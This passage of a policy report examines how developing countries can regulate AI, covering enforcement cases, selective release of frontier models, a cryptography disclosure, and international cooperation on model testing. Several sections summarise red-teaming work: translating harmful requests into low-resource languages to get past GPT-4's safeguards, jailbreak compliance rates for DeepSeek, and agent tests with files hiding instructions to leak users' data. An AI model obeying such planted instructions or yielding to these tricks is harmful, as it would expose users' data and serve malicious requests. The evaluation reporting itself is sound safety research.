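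In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta over its handling of WhatsApp users' data. The case had little to do with AI, but it is useful evidence about how much leverage a developing country has over a large technology company. Meta said in court papers that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria, but it stayed, and later that year it settled a separate $32.8 million case with the country's data protection commission. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Meta now treats Nigerians' data differently.

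Indonesia has no AI ethics council, as Chowdhury and Das complain, yet in January 2026 it became the first country to block Grok over sexual images of real people made without their consent. Malaysia followed a day later. Its regulator had already written to X and xAI, and found their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse. Malaysia restored access later that month and Indonesia did so conditionally at the start of February, after the companies promised stronger safeguards. The blocks, like the one in the Philippines, probably contributed to the change, but they were not the only pressure on the companies, since Britain and California also opened investigations in January.

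These cases show that some developing countries can enforce rules on AI companies, but not that all of them can. Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia each have more than 200 million people, and none of the five countries is low-income. Companies may also have ignored orders from smaller countries without anyone reporting it. Kenya is the most encouraging example for smaller countries because its market is modest, but Worldcoin had people and machines in the country. If a developer offers only a website, a small country has much less to seize or suspend.

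Okolo and Raji count about 38 African countries whose data protection laws cover automated processing of personal data, and judge those laws insufficient for regulating AI. They are right that such laws cannot deal with a model that helps design a weapon. But these laws are already in force, and data protection laws in Kenya and Brazil have so far changed what companies do more than any of the new AI strategies have.

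### Whether a late start is an advantage

Some people think countries with little existing regulation can do better than Europe by designing their AI rules from scratch. SAS's *New report reveals how emerging markets could hold ‘structural advantage’* makes this argument in announcing a December 2025 report that the software company wrote with the Global Center on AI Governance. It argues that rich countries have to fit AI rules around decades of old computer systems and overlapping laws, while many countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia can build in inclusion, sustainability and control over data from the start, much as some regions adopted mobile phones without first laying landlines.

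Developing countries have some advantages over the EU in regulating AI. The EU has had to coordinate 27 governments, while Kazakhstan could put one ministry in charge. Vietnam repealed the AI chapter of another recent law and put its main rules in a single statute, which companies will probably find easier to follow. A country starting now can also see which European duties have been slow or expensive to carry out and leave them out.

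Enforcing AI laws depends on older institutions, whereas mobile networks can be built in districts that never had landlines. To rule on an AI case, a court needs judges, evidence rules and a record of deciding similar disputes. In Brazil and Kenya, older institutions supplied the powers and experience that made enforcement possible, and a country without them would find enforcement harder.

SAS's examples do little to support its case, because they are training programmes and do not show that a new regulator works better than an old one. India's AI for All strategy introduces AI in schools, and Rwanda's Digital Ambassadors Programme takes digital skills to remote communities. SAS also sells data and AI software, so it has a commercial interest in governments building new systems. SAS accepts in its release that shortages of infrastructure, computing power and skilled people remain serious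 barriers.

Starting late on AI regulation is therefore useful mainly because it lets a country keep its law short. Chowdhury and Das recommend one well-funded regulator, government databases that can exchange information, training for officials before they deploy AI, and a focus on two or three sectors. Bangladesh could do all of this more easily than it could set up seven new bodies.

### Which powers work without frontier expertise

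A regulator can usually act without AI specialists when the evidence is in its own country and an ordinary person can understand it. Kenyan judges, for example, could see that people were selling their iris scans. A regulator also does not need to know how a model works to ban a particular use, require a contact person, make a hospital liable for the systems it chooses, or check that a chatbot tells people it is a machine. However, blocking a service or suing its owner still takes lawyers and political will.

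Some paperwork duties also belong in this group. A court can easily tell when a company never did a proper impact assessment, and that failure helped defeat Worldcoin. An assessment may offer poor protection if nobody can judge its contents, but a ministry could begin by punishing missing assessments and learn to criticise weak ones later.

A regulator needs specialists to judge what a model could do or whether a technical fix has worked. Brazil's authority could require Meta to exclude children's accounts from its training data, but checking this would mean tracing the data Meta used. If officials ask a model to attack a power grid and it refuses, they can't conclude that it is unable to, because a better request might have worked. Vietnam's ministry will face this problem whenever a company bases its risk classification on its own tests.

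Bangladesh could start an incident reporting system for dangerous AI answers with a short law, a phone line and a list of hospitals. But deciding whether an answer was a rare accident or a fault in every copy of the model requires someone who can reproduce the answer.

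## Whether limits on access to the strongest models protect or exclude poorer countries

Officials cannot reproduce a model's dangerous answer without access to the model, and in 2026 developers and the US government limited access to several of the strongest models. Such limits worry poorer countries, as Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council on 23 September. He took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Jahangir and Hendrix explain that he feared a few countries or companies would end up controlling who gets the technology.

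The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) reports that Dar called for guardrails and regulation, and agreed that competition is driving a race that nobody can win safely. But he argued that a few companies or governments should not decide how to manage the risks of uncontrolled AI, because everyone would bear them. He also warned that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion. He wanted the UN to handle these questions in forums open to every country. At the same meeting, the United States rejected international controls on AI, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

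Pakistan has its own reasons to be suspicious. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad, 2026), a magazine feature, compares access to AI with the American offer of civilian nuclear technology in 1953, which came with American oversight. It recalls the decades of sanctions that Pakistan later faced over its nuclear programme. The comparison also supports the case for restriction, because Pakistan went on to build nuclear weapons, and supporters of restriction worry about this kind of dual use.

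### What a limit can prevent and what it costs

A model that can find flaws in software gives an advantage to whoever uses it first. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on targets such as hospitals and water treatment plants (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The letter also said that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A developer that gives defenders a new model first can therefore protect people who never use it.

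How far this protection reaches depends on who wrote the software. Suppose selected companies get a model three months before attackers have anything comparable. A bank in Lahore uses Windows on its office computers and a payment system that a local contractor built. If Microsoft has the model, it can repair flaws in Windows and send the bank the updates, so the bank benefits without having access. But nobody with the model is checking the payment system. The contractor can't use the model to check it until the model's developer opens access, and by then attackers may have a similar tool.

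Even the updates carry a risk for organisations that are slow to install them. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed, then attack computers still running the old one. A ministry with outdated copies of Windows may therefore be less safe after an update is released than before.

Regulators lose time as well. If officials in Islamabad first see a model on the day it goes on sale, people will be using it in Urdu and Pashto before the government has tested it in either language. Security agencies that cannot test the model must also guess what an attacker with a similar one could do to the country's power grid. These losses are probably greatest for countries with capable engineers but no frontier developer. A government with no evaluators would gain little from early access until it hired some.

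### Who got the strongest models in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case of selective release. The company had shown that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. In April, Anthropic gave a group of defenders access to the model under the name Project Glasswing instead of putting it on general sale. The launch announcement named 11 partners, all with headquarters in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic said it had also given access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but it did not name them.

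Most of these partners were sensible choices even from Pakistan's point of view, since Apple, Google and Microsoft make the operating systems on most of the world's phones and personal computers, and the Linux Foundation supports software that runs on servers everywhere. JPMorganChase is different because a bank can use the model to search its own systems, and no bank or government from a developing country was among the named partners.

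OpenAI used a narrower limit for its Astra model in September. It planned to release the model widely but give only trusted testers early access to its most powerful cybersecurity abilities, because it said Astra had reached a "critical" threshold in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This kind of limit harms poorer countries less, because a teacher or a software firm in Lahore can still use the rest of the model. The effect on Pakistan's cyber defences depends on whether OpenAI accepts Pakistani banks and security agencies as trusted testers.

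The US government has also limited access. In June, the Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from two frontier systems. This was apparently the block on two Anthropic models that worried European officials. Ahmad reports that the ban affected researchers at international universities and multinational firms that were already using the models, and that access returned at the end of the month. A less visible form of control came to light in December. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking and cybersecurity agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

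| Limit | What a bank in Lahore may gain | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for selected companies | Repairs to widely used software | The chance to search its own systems early |
| One ability held back from most users | Less misuse of that ability | A strong defensive tool, unless it qualifies as a tester |
| Ban on foreign nationals | Little, unless the ban stops foreign attackers | A service that its staff may already depend on |
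| Government blocks a release | Protection from a model that may be dangerous | Any benefit of the model, and any way to question the decision |

The ban on foreign nationals is the hardest of these limits to defend as a safety measure. The US government may reasonably fear that a foreign intelligence service could pose as a university. But a ban by nationality would stop a Pakistani researcher from testing a hospital chatbot and still let an American criminal use the same model. A limit based on what an organisation does, such as maintaining software or running a hospital, is easier to justify and could allow access for organisations in any country.

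Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping therefore applies to some of these limits much more than others. One practical test is whether a security team in a poorer country can find out the conditions for access, apply, and learn when the limit will end. An official in Islamabad can't do any of this when an American agency blocks a model in secret, even if the agency has good reasons.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

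Access to information can be as unequal as access to models. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

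VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately discussing their progress with the US government since the summer. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it, and it is unclear whether all three did.

Other countries learned less, and most probably learned it later. On 2 December, the NSA and two other American bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The NSA did not specify which systems (Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Britain had a better source. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of its National Cyber Security Centre,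 said the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not say when, but he could confirm that the discovery was new and valid.

No developing country has publicly said that the companies or the US government told it in advance, and neither the joint statement nor the reporting on Britain's briefing mentions a developing country being told. Some may still have known, because governments usually keep classified briefings secret. India's computer emergency team published an advisory on preparing for quantum computing on 4 December, two days after the American warning, according to Makhana Mornings' *CERT-In* (2026). The timing fits either a private briefing or officials reading the news.

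There was a good reason to tell few governments the details. If each government that received them had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five governments and about 85% with 190. A leak of the method could have helped attackers everywhere, including in the country that leaked it.

This argument is much weaker against an early warning that left out the details. A general notice in the summer that organisations should replace older encryption sooner would have revealed far less than publishing the method, and given a ministry with a small budget several more months to plan. It would still have carried some risk, because rival intelligence agencies might have guessed the reason for it. Poorer countries were also not the only ones kept waiting, since an ordinary American hospital had to wait until December too.

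The main advice, now available to everyone, is to move to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers as well. But officials without the details, such as a regulator in Dhaka, cannot easily judge how fast to move or which of the existing examples fits the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what they found, plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain's agency has kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. India's advisory sets no single deadline, according to Makhana Mornings, but gives priority to systems that the public can reach and to records that will still be sensitive years from now.

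Some protection will arrive without government action. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already covers about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the improvement. The same updates reach phones in Dhaka, but not phones that their makers no longer support. Website owners have less choice. According to Hindustan Times' *An AI finding, an NSA warning, a Chrome deadline* (2026), Google's Chrome browser will start warning users away from sites that use P-256 certificates, a common way for a site to prove its identity, on 15 March 2027. A clinic in Zambia whose site uses one will have to meet a deadline that an American company set, about 100 days after the public warning.

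Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he said would remain "the domain of national security". That is some reassurance for ordinary bank customers, but not for foreign ministries, because other states are the most likely to want their messages. The NSA both protects American networks and breaks foreign codes, so it has a conflict of interest when it learns of a weakness in encryption that other governments use. There is no public evidence that it has exploited this weakness, but a Pakistani official could reasonably wonder whether it has.

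General warnings about AI and cyberattacks have been shared more equally. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) publicly warned that such attacks could be months away. In July, Anthropic published two cryptographic findings in detail because neither affected any system in use. One was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and the other was an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Researchers in Lahore could read these as easily as those in London. Treating the December findings differently was reasonable, but it means that companies share the most dangerous discoveries least equally.

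### Whether safeguards work in every language

Experiments in different languages give some reason to doubt that a safeguard added in California also works in Kampala. The case for controlling AI where it is built depends on safeguards working in both places.

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, put the same 520 harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4 in English and 12 other languages. The model gave harmful answers to under 1% of the requests in English, 16% in Guarani, 29% in Hmong, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. Someone who tried all four of these low-resource languages could get a harmful answer to 79% of the requests, compared with 11% for someone who tried four widely used languages, including Hindi and Italian.

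GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the models of 2026 fail. The experiment also measured deliberate misuse, and a nurse who asks an honest question in Zulu may face quite different errors. It still shows that a developer can test a safeguard thoroughly in English and not know that it barely works in another language. Anyone with translation software can exploit such a gap, so developers have a reason to close it even if they care only about attacks on rich countries.

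*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes more recent tests that covered a wider range of harms. In an exercise led by Singapore, the international network of government AI evaluators, which includes Kenya, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. People and another AI model judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm.

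The AI judge's reliability varied between languages too. Developers often use one model to grade another because having people read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. If the judge misunderstands Kiswahili, it may pass a dangerous answer, and the developer will then report that a safeguard works when it doesn't. A few fluent speakers could catch this by checking a sample of the answers.

Neither experiment covered the restricted models of 2026, so it is uncertain how well their safeguards work in languages like Luganda or Tigrinya. Selective release could make this harder to find out if the early testers are mostly American software companies, which will look for flaws in code. Few of them will have a reason to ask about medicine in Tigrinya. Including an evaluator from East Africa would cost the developer little and could reveal faults before general release.

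### What open-weight models change

Releasing a model's weights gives up much of the power to exclude other countries from using it. If the Commerce Department had in June ordered the developer of an open-weight model to stop serving foreigners, a copy on a server in Lahore would have kept working. A hospital can run its own copy without sending patients' records abroad, and local engineers can train the model further in Urdu.

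Open weights also help regulators. Officials who want to reproduce a dangerous answer can keep the version that gave it, whereas developers of closed models may change or retire theirs. Officials can also inspect an open model's internals without asking for permission. The health ministry that wants to test a chatbot in Tigrinya could therefore learn more about an open-weight model than about a more capable closed one, if it can pay for the engineers and computing power.

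This independence also means that nobody else can withdraw or correct the model. Anyone who has the parameters can retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. Misuse is harder to detect too. A company that hosts a model may notice when hundreds of accounts send similar scam messages, but it can't see what a gang does with a model running on the gang's own computer. This makes the mobile-money scams that worry the UN Scientific Panel even harder to investigate.

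Open-weight releases limit what restrictions on other models can achieve. If a company withholds a model that can attack power grids, and another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model nine months later, the restriction has delayed the threat by nine months. Countries with access to defensive tools could use that time to prepare, but those without it would have to start when the threat arrived. This is probably the best argument for including poorer countries' defenders in selective releases.

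Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and people in developing countries already use Chinese AI. *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (Microsoft, 2026) estimated that use of the Chinese model DeepSeek was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. It put DeepSeek's market share at 11–14% in several African countries, including Ethiopia and Uganda. Microsoft sells competing products, and its estimates are for 2025, but they suggest that Chinese models had a real but minority share in these countries.

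Most ordinary users of DeepSeek choose its free chatbot over downloading the model's parameters, because the chatbot needs no equipment, so these figures don't show that Africans were getting the benefits of open weights. Chatbot conversations go to the company's servers in China, and the company can change or withdraw the service. A clinic that uses the chatbot depends on a foreign supplier, just as it would with an American one. It becomes more independent only if the clinic or a local firm runs its own copy of the model.

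Safety is another concern. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models against American ones. Under a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The center belongs to a government that regards China as its main rival in AI, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. The result also matters more for DeepSeek's chatbot than for its downloadable models, because a determined criminal can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model.

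Poorer countries may do best with different models for different tasks. For answering patients' questions, a modest open-weight model could be safer than a stronger one that a ministry has never been able to examine, provided the ministry has tested the open-weight model in the local language and nobody can change it without the ministry's knowledge. A national bank that wants to find flaws in its payment system before criminals do may need the strongest model available, which it can get only if the developer and the developer's government agree.

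## Which kinds of international cooperation could narrow the gap

A government that cannot get access to a frontier model, or has nobody who can judge one, can borrow some of what it lacks from abroad. Seven kinds of cooperation come up most often, and they provide quite different things:

| Instrument | What it transfers | Main cost | Record so far | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model testing | Practice in designing and scoring tests | Staff time | Three published exercises | The same few countries always run the models |
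| Shared evaluation tools | Software, test questions and methods | Little to copy, more to use | An open-source toolkit and joint guidance | Nobody has the time or computing power to use them |
| Secondments | Practical skill | Salaries and living costs | Long used in nuclear cooperation | Trained officials leave for better pay |
| Regional safety institutes | A shared team and equipment | Millions of dollars a year each | Proposals for shared computing power | Larger members set the priorities |
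| Incident notification | Early warning | A small office | No worldwide duty to notify for AI | Those who know of an incident keep quiet |
| Regulatory reliance | Another regulator's assessment | A few people to read and check it | Routine for medicines, barely begun for AI | The assessed model differs from the one in use |
| Pooled finance | Money | Billions of dollars sought | Appeals and plans | The money goes to data centres |

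### Three rounds of joint testing

Joint testing by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the best publicly documented form of cooperation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to work out what each member did in the network's three exercises.

In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on three benchmarks. The United States ran a test in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The other members gave "input", but the report does not name them.

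The second exercise, in February 2025, combined a cybersecurity part led by the UK with the ten-language test of safeguards led by Singapore. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safeguards of the two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, were weakest against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules) and strongest against requests to violate intellectual property. In every language, the share of acceptable answers was within roughly 10–15% of the English result.

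These reassuring averages hid some odd failures. In Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. Adan and colleagues also report that the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili. A Kenyan ministry's choice of model could therefore matter more than the general gap between English and Kiswahili.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. The UK again led on cybersecurity, and Singapore led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that each agent got 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden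 instructions to send the user's private data to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools.

The better agent passed 46% of its tasks on average, and the other passed 23%. Not every failure involved harm, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use a tool. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in such an execution failure. With 156 tasks per language and only one run, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. The exercise is therefore more useful for its lessons about method than as a safety ranking.

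The main lesson was that automated scoring worked badly. Two other AI models judged the agents' behaviour and disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The models were usually too lenient, and they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. At a disagreement rate of 30%, a judge would misgrade about 47 of the 156 tasks.

### What Kenya contributed and gained

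Kenya is the only developing country that took part as a member. In the second exercise, its staff reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks, with simulated tools, on fraud such as phishing and impersonation. These made up about an eighth of the fraud tasks. France was the only other country outside the two leaders to contribute new ones. Kenya also helped analyse the cybersecurity results.

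In return, Kenya got evidence about how models behave in Kiswahili, experience designing tests for agents, and credit as a co-author. Its role grew between the two exercises, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in either one. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Nothing in the reports shows that Kenya received computing power or a right to repeat the agent tests.

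Both reports list the same four Kenyans as contributors. This continuity is valuable because people learn evaluation mostly by doing it. But the gain depends on so few people that Kenya would lose half of that experience if two of them left to work for a bank.

Lack of money does not fully explain the division of work, since Canada could afford model runs but, like Kenya, has none recorded. It is unclear from the reports whether the two countries chose their roles, and the reports may cover the leaders' work in more detail than everyone else's. India's position was weaker than Kenya's because the network had no Indian member. It tested models in Hindi and Telugu, but no Indian institute had a say in how to score the models.

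Adan and colleagues want each participant to lead at least one group of tasks, receive model access and computing power directly, and be free to publish separately and reuse the tools. The leading institutes would lose some control and perhaps work more slowly. These conditions still seem worthwhile if the purpose is to build capacity, because a country that has only graded models' answers will struggle to investigate a dangerous answer by itself.

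A more immediate problem is that the joint exercises may have stopped. As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found none published after the July 2025 exercise. The network changed its focus in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It has since concentrated on guidance. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says that its AI centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a government body, but because the network works by agreement, it could have trouble testing an American model if the US government objected.

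### Tools and people

Shared tools are the cheapest form of help. Singapore ran the joint exercises on Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit, and Vij and colleagues report that the multilingual questions and scoring methods are publicly available through the toolkit. Both models in that exercise were also open-weight. Kenya, or a country outside the network such as Tanzania, could therefore repeat the Kiswahili tests without Singapore's help if it had the staff and could rent the computing power.

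The network completed its first joint guidance for evaluators in 2026. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and finding faults in the test itself. According to AISI, France's evaluation institute advises teams with little time or money to first identify the decision a test will inform and the result that would change it, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. A health ministry could apply this advice straight away, for example by deciding before it tests a chatbot that more than two dangerous answers in 500 would stop the purchase.

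A shortage of computing power is often not the obstacle to such work. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve AI evaluation projects connected with Africa. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu with only about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips, which would cost about $60 at $3 an hour. In another project, researchers in Barcelona used a single ordinary graphics card to test a model on fetal scans from hospitals in five African countries. The African clinicians collected images but had no recorded part in the design or analysis, and a new data centre in Africa would not have changed that.

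Secondments are probably the best way to pass on skill, because officials work beside people who already have it. An evaluator from Dhaka might spend a year at the institute in London or Singapore, help to test several models and then go home. If each place cost $150,000, including salary, two places for each of 118 countries would cost about $35 million a year. A developer may offer a job to someone who can test frontier models before the year is over, so the home ministry needs to have a decently paid post waiting. Short courses avoid this problem, but mainly because they teach too little to attract such offers.

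### Relying on another regulator, as with medicines

Medicines regulators in small countries practise regulatory reliance rather than repeating every clinical trial. They give weight to another regulator's assessment, but they make their own decision and answer for it. This differs from recognition, in which one country simply accepts another's approval.

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs one of the main systems. Since 2001 it has assessed medicines for diseases such as HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, inspected the factories that make them, and published a list of products that meet its standards. If the manufacturer agrees, the WHO shares its confidential reports with national regulators, dozens of which take part. The regulators check that the product is the same one the WHO assessed, consider any issues specific to their country, and aim to decide within 90 days. Zambia, Zimbabwe,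 Botswana and Namibia began a different arrangement in 2013. Their assessors review applications together, which lets the less experienced learn from the others, and each country then makes its own decision.

Relying on another country's regulator does not remove the need for local checks. In 2022, about 70 children in The Gambia died of kidney injury, which investigators linked to contaminated syrups from India, though Indian officials disputed the link. The manufacturer had an Indian licence, but that gave little assurance about the contents of these syrups, which it made for export, and The Gambia had no laboratory that could test them.

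To apply reliance to AI, Britain's institute could test a chatbot and, with the developer's consent, give Kenya's health ministry the full report. The ministry would confirm that clinics would get the same version with the same safeguards. Because the British test was in English, the ministry would then ask the chatbot a few hundred questions in Kiswahili and other local languages before making its own decision. Regulators in hot countries similarly check whether a medicine approved in Europe will keep in the heat.

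The comparison with medicines is limited in several ways. A developer can change a chatbot overnight, whereas a tablet has a fixed formula. Medicines regulators broadly agree on what a trial must measure, but evaluators are still working out how to score an AI agent. Most governments also do not require approval before a company releases an AI model, so they often have no decision that a foreign assessment could inform. The AI institutes in London and Singapore mostly publish research and advice, and do not issue licences that others could rely on.

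Cooperation is most likely to start in healthcare, where regulators already exist. India Med Today's *India joins Health AI Global Regulatory Network* reports that Indian bodies will share safety protocols and monitor how AI performs in clinics, alongside network members such as the UK and Singapore. This exchange does not commit India to rely on a British assessment, but regulators need some experience of each other's work before they can sensibly trust it.

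### Aviation audits

Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited how well its member governments oversee aviation safety. Its auditors check whether a country has aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a proper process for licensing airlines, and whether it fixes the problems it finds. They look at files and interview staff, which gives them much better evidence than an AI readiness index can get from websites. ICAO publishes a score for each country and a warning if it finds a serious failure.

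ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other governments can act on its audits, which work partly because a bad result costs a country money. In 2015 ICAO issued a public warning about how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding new flights, and the United States lowered its own rating of Thailand's oversight. Thailand re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

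AI auditors could run a shutdown drill, which readiness indices leave out, and ask how a ministry handled its last three incident reports. This would be useful even without a published score. But aviation audits depend on two things that AI lacks. Governments have agreed detailed standards for aircraft, crews and airports over about eighty years, so auditors know what to ask. Airlines also need permission to land abroad, so other countries can penalise poor supervision by refusing it. Nobody could put similar pressure on Bangladesh for failing to supervise an imported chatbot, and the people most at risk would be Bangladeshis. Without a penalty, AI audits would need funding to help countries that do poorly.

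### Nuclear cooperation and early warning

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both helps countries and inspects them. Its technical cooperation programme sends experts and equipment to about 150 countries and territories and pays for their scientists to train abroad. Governments fund the programme through voluntary contributions and usually pay most of the yearly target, which was around €90 million in the early 2020s. In one of its better-known successes, the programme helped Zanzibar's main island get rid of the tsetse fly in the 1990s, after scientists released large numbers of males sterilised by radiation.

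The programme has lasted because it is part of the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they can expect help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The agency can also withhold help, as it did in 2007 when it cut back projects in Iran.

AI has no such bargain, and copying this one would be difficult. Inspectors can account for uranium by weighing it, but a model's parameters can be copied onto a few disks without removing the original. Most developing countries have no frontier model to inspect, so they have little to offer in exchange for help. The nuclear programme is also an awkward model for governance because much of its work concerns cancer treatment, crops and water. This work is worth funding, but it can improve a country's radiotherapy without improving its nuclear regulator. AI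 programmes that pay mostly for farming apps would likewise bring benefits without improving AI regulation.

Early warning is easier to copy. In 1986, Swedish scientists detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them across a border. Under a similar convention for AI, the developer or the government that supervises it could give every country the prompt notice that Australia did not get about the Medicare intrusion.

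Countries downwind of a reactor can measure radiation for themselves, but a ministry in Lusaka may never notice that an AI agent has been inside its network, so it depends far more on the honesty of whoever knows. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked at the Barbados summit in November for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Reports of near misses are harder to get, since a company has little reason to disclose one that nobody else saw. Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report their own mistakes.

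A notification system also needs reports from ordinary users, and few of the countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed have a stable way to collect them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a count of recorded AI incidents that rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The count comes from a monitor that relies on news reports, so part of the rise must reflect greater press interest. The monitor would also miss incidents that the press didn't cover, such as a scam in Luganda that no newspaper reported.

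### Where the money would go

The largest proposal for funding these measures is a Global Fund on AI. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways of financing AI capacity building, as the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* records. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, the resulting report of July 2025 offered many options, including joint financing with development banks, grants that depend on results, bonds that raise money early against donors' later payments, and cancelling debts if the debtor spends the money on AI capacity.

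Before the Geneva meeting, Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (United Nations). Five American companies were expected to spend more than that on AI infrastructure every two days in 2026. The fund still seems to be a proposal. Xinhua reports that the Barbados summit urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in developing countries' AI capacity, but mentions no pledges. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so the fund will soon lose its best-known advocate.

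The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) have a more detailed plan. They launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026, and UNDP (2026) says it will "orchestrate" $1 billion a year for ten years, which mostly means steering money that governments, development banks and private investors already have. The two institutions plan to study each country's opportunities, prepare projects and bring in investors, starting with five countries and reaching twenty by the end of 2027. They hope to contribute to 25 million jobs and up to $1 trillion in extra output by 2035. In October 2026, they were still moving from "launch to delivery".

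Neither plan gives a figure for governance spending. The Global Fund would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". The money for skills could go to training regulators or to programming courses. The African initiative's examples of AI use are advice for farmers, credit for market traders, quality control in factories and decision support in clinics. Someone will need to test at least the clinical tools.

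The share of funding for governance could be very small. Brazil's AI plan gives oversight less than half of one per cent of its budget. The same share of the Global Fund would be a one-time sum of less than $15 million. If the African initiative set aside 1%, it would have $10 million a year for oversight across the continent's 54 countries. A health ministry would benefit more from a fund whose initial terms reserve a fixed share for testing and regulation than from a larger fund without one.

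The length of funding also matters. All twelve projects that Adan and colleagues studied ran on temporary resources such as grants or free credits from cloud companies. None had a permanent team with its own computing power and several years to follow models as they changed. A developer that provides free credits can also decline to renew them after an unwelcome result, which is a good reason to pay for evaluators' computing power in cash.

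### One institute per country, or ten regional ones

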